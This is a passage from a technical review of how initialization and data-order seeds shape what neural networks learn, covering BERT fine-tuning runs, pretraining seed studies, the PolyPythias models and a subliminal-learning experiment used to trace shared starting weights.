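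When two features are nearly tied, this distinction affects which batches could determine the one a network learns. On ambiguous training data, the leading feature soon accounts for every label. Little error then remains for late batches to strengthen the other feature, so early batches should matter more. If both features are imperfect and the network continues to use both, a run of batches that favours the square could make the network rely more on it until the next few hundred batches reverse the shift.

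### How many weights are random

Studies may also disagree because the initialization seed sets fewer weights in some than in others, which might make it matter less. But in the BERT fine-tuning grids, where the seed sets very few weights, varying the initialization still produced about as much spread as varying the order. Where training magnifies small changes, a single-bit change can be enough to produce this much spread.

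The number of random weights should matter more where small changes do not grow to full size, as with the image generators and, to a lesser extent, the MNIST networks. None of these studies varied only this number, so its importance is hard to judge. Comparing BERT with an image generator also changes the task, the optimizer and the measure.

### What each study measured

The studies also use different measures, and a seed can affect one much more than another. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained ten networks for each of several image tasks. For one standard architecture on CIFAR-10, overall accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points. Accuracy on individual classes varied considerably more, but gains in one class partly offset losses in another.

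Results varied most for small groups. Zhuang and colleagues also trained networks to detect an attribute in photographs of faces. The training data had 22,880 women with the attribute but only 1,387 men, and accuracy for men varied disproportionately from run to run. In Ganesh and colleagues' data, women with high salaries were the smallest group, and the network's predictions changed for nearly twice the percentage of them as of any other group.

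Data order may have had such a strong effect on fairness because a few batches with unusually many women from the high-salary group can change the network's accuracy on that group without noticeably changing its overall score. Ganesh and colleagues' measure of overall performance was relatively stable even though the fairness gap varied widely, so a researcher who looked only at overall performance would have missed the effect of order.

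None of these measures shows which features a network uses. Two networks that differ by one bit may disagree on a tenth of the images and still rely on the same features, because small differences in the weights can change the answer for any image near the boundary between two classes. Networks that rely on different features can also have equal accuracy, as the circle and square networks showed. The one-bit experiments therefore show that training magnifies small differences in predictions, but not that the choice between two features is equally sensitive. Testing this would require repeating the experiments on a task where the experimenter can identify the learned rule, such as the parentheses task.

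## Pretrained models: what the initialization seed still decides

Most of the networks that learned a rule from ambiguous data started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from weights that an earlier run, the pretraining, has already shaped. Chance therefore enters at two stages, each with its own pair of seeds:

| Stage | What the initialization seed sets | What the order seed sets |
|---|---|---|
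| **Pretraining** | Nearly every starting weight in the network | The order of a very large general dataset |
| **Fine-tuning** | A new output layer, an adapter, or nothing | The order of the examples for one task |

A researcher who downloads a pretrained model and fine-tunes it with several seeds varies only the bottom row.

### One BERT, fine-tuned a hundred times

McCoy and colleagues did this with BERT-base, in the 100 runs described earlier that had equal scores despite real differences. The network classified whether the first of two sentences implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Only the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples changed between runs.

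On ordinary test pairs, the runs had similar scores and also gave mostly the same answers. Two runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the 9,815 pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

HANS, the test built to catch superficial cues, includes sentence pairs that check whether a model assumes the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the same words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 5% to 55% across runs, and guessing would give 50%. The runs were fairly consistent on the other five main categories of the test, so they differed mostly in how far they relied on shared words.

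Even the best run did little better than guessing on these pairs, while nearly all runs did very well on pairs where the shortcut works. So all the runs relied on word overlap, some much more than others, rather than splitting into a group that had learned grammar and a group that had learned word overlap.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many end points that fit the data about equally well, and that nothing strongly favors one over the others. They present their question as one about chance in the initial weights, but they also varied the data order, so their results can't show how much of the spread came from initialization. Because all 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, the experiment also can't show how much a different pretraining run would have changed the reliance on shared words.

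### Pretraining seeds with the same loss and different results

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* varies the pretraining run, using small transformers in an artificial setting. The training text describes 5,175 cities, each identified only by a number. A typical line, "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", gives the distance between two cities, and the text includes six other kinds of geometric statement. It never gives the cities' coordinates, so a network that predicts these lines well has to build some kind of internal map.

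The experimenters pretrained the same six-layer network with 278 seeds, each of which set both the starting weights and the data order. They then fine-tuned every network on the new task of finding the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The out-of-distribution test examples mixed cities from the two groups, and answers within 10 degrees of the true angle counted as correct.

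The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but the best score each network reached on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Random answers would score 6%, and always giving the most common angle would score 10%. The experimenters set the threshold for real generalization at 20.5%, and 216 of the 278 networks fell short of it. Most of those had still learned the fine-tuning task, since the median score on familiar kinds of example was 89%. Pretraining loss was little help in identifying the networks that generalized well. Of the 27 with the lowest loss, two scored 30% or more, close to the rate among all 278.

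To compare the two stages, the experimenters fine-tuned some of the pretrained networks repeatedly, changing only the order of the fine-tuning examples:

| Pretrained networks | Fine-tuning orders for each | Share of variance due to the pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| **7, chosen to range from poor to excellent** | 14 | 89.9% |
| **43, drawn at random** | 10 | 73.6% |

The second figure is fairer because choosing extreme networks exaggerates the differences between them. In the random sample, the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points between pretrained networks and 2.1 points between fine-tunings of the same network.

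The order of the fine-tuning examples had a large effect only on the middling networks, whose starting weights did not determine whether they would score high or low. One of these networks scored 9% with one order and 31% with another. The excellent and good networks never scored below 31%, and the poor ones never scored above 10%.

The 73.6% is attributable to the pretrained networks, not strictly to their seeds, because all the fine-tunings in a group began from the same saved weights. Repeating the pretraining with the same seed on other hardware might have produced a different network, as rounding differences did with image classifiers, and the 73.6% includes any such chance variation.

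### How pretraining affects later generalization

The experimenters traced the differences to the internal map. In separate runs, they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout training, and the score on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. Feeding in other cities' coordinates instead left the score at 17%.

They also trained two poor networks to imitate the internal activity of an excellent one, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. Scores rose from below 10% to 28% and 27%. When the poor networks were trained to imitate the excellent network's outputs instead, their scores stayed at 7%, even though their predictions on pretraining text became more like the excellent network's. The poor networks therefore scored badly because of how they represented the cities.

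This explanation is incomplete. Even with imitation, the poor networks stayed far below 90%, and simple measurements of the map's geometry barely predicted which networks would do well.

### Crossing pretraining initialization with pretraining order

When one pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order, comparing seeds can't show which of the two makes a good network. The experimenters therefore took the initializations and data orders from ten seeds and pretrained a network with each of the 100 combinations. Of the networks with the ten original combinations, three had scored between 30% and 41% and four between 6% and 13%.

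The starting weights of good seeds did not tend to do well with other data orders, as we would expect them to if they explained the seeds' success. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its starting weights under the other nine orders was −0.12. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its data order under the other nine sets of starting weights was 0.02. The best seed's starting weights averaged 15% with other orders, and its order averaged 18% with other starting weights.

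New combinations of these parts did no better than fresh seeds. Of the 90 combinations, 14 (16%) passed the 20.5% threshold, compared with 22% of the original 278 runs. The best combination scored 36%, although the two seeds that supplied its parts had scored 30% and 25%.

This looks like the large interaction in the BERT fine-tuning grids, but ten seeds are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.55, and the interval for the second is about as wide. If initialization alone explained 30% of the variance, we would expect a correlation of about 0.5 or higher, since these seeds ranged so widely. The result is therefore evidence against either the initialization seed or the order seed being dominant, but a modest main effect of either could have gone undetected. Comparing the averages of all ten initializations would make better use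 of the 100 scores than correlating them with the ten original scores.

Each combination also had only one pretraining run, so this grid, like the BERT grids, can't separate interaction from noise. Variation between fine-tunings is too small to explain a range of 6% to 41%, but rounding during 656,000 steps of pretraining might explain some of it.

### Ten pretraining runs of a real language model

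Few groups can afford to pretrain a language model many times, so much of the research on pretraining seeds relies on PolyPythias, the repeated runs by van der Wal and colleagues described earlier. Each run takes 143,000 steps through the Pile, a collection of English text with 300 billion tokens, and has 154 saved versions. The runs' agreement on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to a only moderate level by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because all the models first settled on the same wrong default answer.

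In these runs the order seed changes the training sequences themselves as well as their order. The software shuffles whole documents, joins them and cuts the result into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a new seed puts different documents side by side and cuts them in different places.

The lottery study repeated part of its work on these models. The researchers taught each model facts about invented people, such as the city where a person lives and the country that city is in. They then asked it to name the country for people whose two facts it had not been trained to combine. Across the ten runs at each size, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. They used only one fine-tuning seed, so the variation can't be divided between pretraining and fine-tuning. The ten larger models include the two whose pretraining was unstable, which may account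 for some of their wider range.

Imitation helped here too. Training the worst 160-million-parameter model to match a better model's activity in a late layer raised it from 22% to 40%, while training it to match its own earlier activity raised it to 26%.

PolyPythias also includes six 160-million-parameter models meant to separate the two causes. Three "data-seed" models should differ from the standard model only in data order, and three "weight-seed" models should differ from it only in initialization.

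### The weight-seed models that share their weights

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared the earliest saved versions of the weight-seed models. Each model had its own random weights at step 0, but by step 1 it had exact copies of the standard model's starting weights instead.

The finished models' weights confirm that training continued from the copies. Some rows of the token embedding table correspond to no token, so the training text never affects them and they only shrink at a steady rate. In all three finished models, these rows still matched the standard model's starting values except in scale.

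The weight-seed models therefore share an initialization and a data order with the standard model. Tang and colleagues found one remaining difference. The first step had a learning rate of zero, so it changed no weights, but the optimizer, Adam, still added that step's gradient to its running averages. That gradient was computed from the random weights that were then discarded. Adam kept the averages, so each model continued training with slightly different ones. By the end of training, this difference had moved the weight-seed models about as far from the standard model as a new data order moved the data-seed models. This was an accidental version of the one-bit experiments, at the scale of a language model.

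The data-seed models have a smaller problem. They share the standard model's initialization, as intended, but their data orders don't match those of the ordinary PolyPythias runs with the same seed numbers, as they should. Tang and colleagues found this by checking which rare tokens each model had not yet been trained on early in training, which helps identify its data order. If the orders had matched, each such pair would have shared an order and differed in initialization. As it is, none of the released models that Tang and colleagues checked can isolate the effect of initialization.

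### A finding about data order that loses its comparison

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) used the same models in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* to study which texts shape a language model at each stage of pretraining. They measured a passage's influence by how far its gradient moves the weights towards their final values. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, literature was relatively influential early in pretraining, and science and computing became relatively more influential later.

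Nishida and colleagues then compared how this pattern varied with each seed. It was almost identical across the weight-seed models and varied a little more across the data-seed models, mainly because one of the data-seed models had a different mix of subjects among its least influential passages. They cautiously concluded that data order may have a somewhat larger effect than initialization.

The audit removes the basis for that comparison. If the weight-seed models all began training from the same weights, their similarity shows only that a small disturbance to the optimizer does not change the pattern, not what a new initialization would do. The variation among the data-seed models is still evidence that data order matters, but it cannot be compared with the effect of initialization.

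The data-seed results may also be flawed. Nishida and colleagues sampled passages from the data each model was processing at each stage. If they used the published data orders to locate those passages, some came from the wrong stage.

The paper's broader conclusion is better supported. The ordinary PolyPythias runs do differ in both initialization and data order, and the pattern of influence was similar across all but one failed run. So neither seed seems to have a large effect on this measure, regardless of which has the larger one.

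### A trace of the starting weights

Tang and colleagues needed models that differed only in initialization, so they had new ones trained. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from output unrelated to that trait. They fine-tuned a "teacher" to prefer a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" on those numbers and checked whether it preferred the animal more than students fine-tuned on an unbiased model's numbers did.

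| What teacher and student shared in pretraining | Students that beat every comparison student | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Everything (the same model)** | 97% | 35.3 |
| **Initialization only** | 47% | 6.0 |
| **Data order only** | 16% | 1.9 |
| **Neither** | 19% | 0.8 |

Sharing an initialization raised the share of students that picked up the preference from 19% to 47%, while sharing a data order made no clear difference. Something about the starting weights therefore survived 143,000 steps of pretraining on different sequences of text.

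The new models ran on different hardware from the originals, which could have hidden a benefit of sharing a data order. One new model repeated the standard model's training with the same initialization, data order and software version. Preferences passed between it and the original only about as strongly as between models with the same initialization and different orders. Sharing the order added little once the hardware had changed, but the effect of the initialization remained.

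A likely reason is that two networks with the same starting weights keep similar units in the same positions, so a change that suits one also suits the other. If so, the result is evidence about the networks' internal arrangement, which needn't affect which feature they use for a task. The advantage also depended on the method, since pairs built from the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned directly from the teacher's next-token probabilities.

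### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more predictable

Longer pretraining might reduce the effect of the fine-tuning seeds. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues this from research on linear connections between networks. Two networks are linearly connected if blending their weights, in any proportion, gives a network with no higher loss than theirs. Fine-tuned BERT models are often not connected to one another, and those that are connected tend to respond similarly to unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a similar model pretrained for much longer on more data, were connected.

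The post suggests that long pretraining breaks the near tie before fine-tuning begins, by making one set of features clearly the most useful for the new task, so that every run adopts it. By the same argument, the post predicts that large language models, which typically go through their pretraining data only once, will resemble BERT, with different runs learning different features.

The evidence for this is thin, and the post was, by its own account, written in two hours. RoBERTa was trained on more data and for longer than BERT, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. In a cleaner experiment that compared earlier and later versions of a single RoBERTa model, later versions were more likely to give connected results, but the experiment trained only one pair of networks for each condition.

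In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues tested stability more directly. They copied a network, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both on identical batches, so any divergence came from the starting weights. They then measured how much the loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights.

In networks trained from scratch, changing the weights early in training by just 0.01% of their initial scale was enough for copies with and without the change to reach different solutions. This sensitivity fell quickly within the first 2% of training. Halfway through training, a change of about 10% was needed to produce different solutions.

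The effect of more pretraining on stability depended on the model. ResNet-50, an image classifier, became more stable. Vision transformers, which apply the design of language models to images, became about ten times less stable on one task. The language models BERT and OLMo also became less stable on some tasks. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that too much pretraining fits a network too closely to its original data.

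Both accounts could be right if stability rises with pretraining up to a point and then falls. But Altıntaş and colleagues' BERT results contradict any simple claim that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning less sensitive. Their measure also shows only that two networks ended in different places, and such networks may still follow the same rule.

### Larger models and adapters

Few experiments separate the two fine-tuning seeds in larger models. The RoBERTa-large study by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, did not separate them, and RoBERTa-large is small by current standards. The study does show how much individual answers can vary between runs. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.8 points, but two runs gave the same answer to only 79% of the questions.

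Some of their other figures should be read with caution. On one version of RTE, accuracy averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, while on another version it averaged 84%. A standard deviation that large on a two-label task suggests that some runs failed to train. They also report that pairs of runs on MRPC were both correct on just 52% of the items. That can't be right, because two networks that each answer 90% of the items correctly must both be correct on at least 80%.

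The fine-tuning initialization seed sets far more random values when the model is trained with adapters. McCoy and colleagues' output layer had about 2,300 random weights, while the rank-8 LoRA adapters that Tang and colleagues attached to the attention and feed-forward layers of a 160-million-parameter model had about 500,000 random starting values. The rank is the number of rows in each adapter's random matrix A, and it limits how many independent directions in a layer's input the adapter can respond to.

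The first LoRA update, −ηGAᵀA, suggests how those values could decide a near tie between two features. Suppose the features correspond to unrelated directions in a layer's input, and the data favor both equally. If we ignore interference between them, the first update strengthens each feature in proportion to the squared length of its direction after multiplication by A. For a random A of rank 8, one feature is strengthened at least twice as much as the other under about 35% of initialization seeds. At rank 64, this happens under fewer than 1%.

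On this reasoning, the initialization seed should matter more for low-rank adapters. The imbalance may be smaller in practice, though, because a network has dozens of adapters and their random differences would partly cancel. Tang and colleagues' results can't test the prediction, because one seed set both the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples.

The speech language model described earlier is a clearer case, because its runs differed widely on unfamiliar recordings even though there were no weights for the initialization seed to set.
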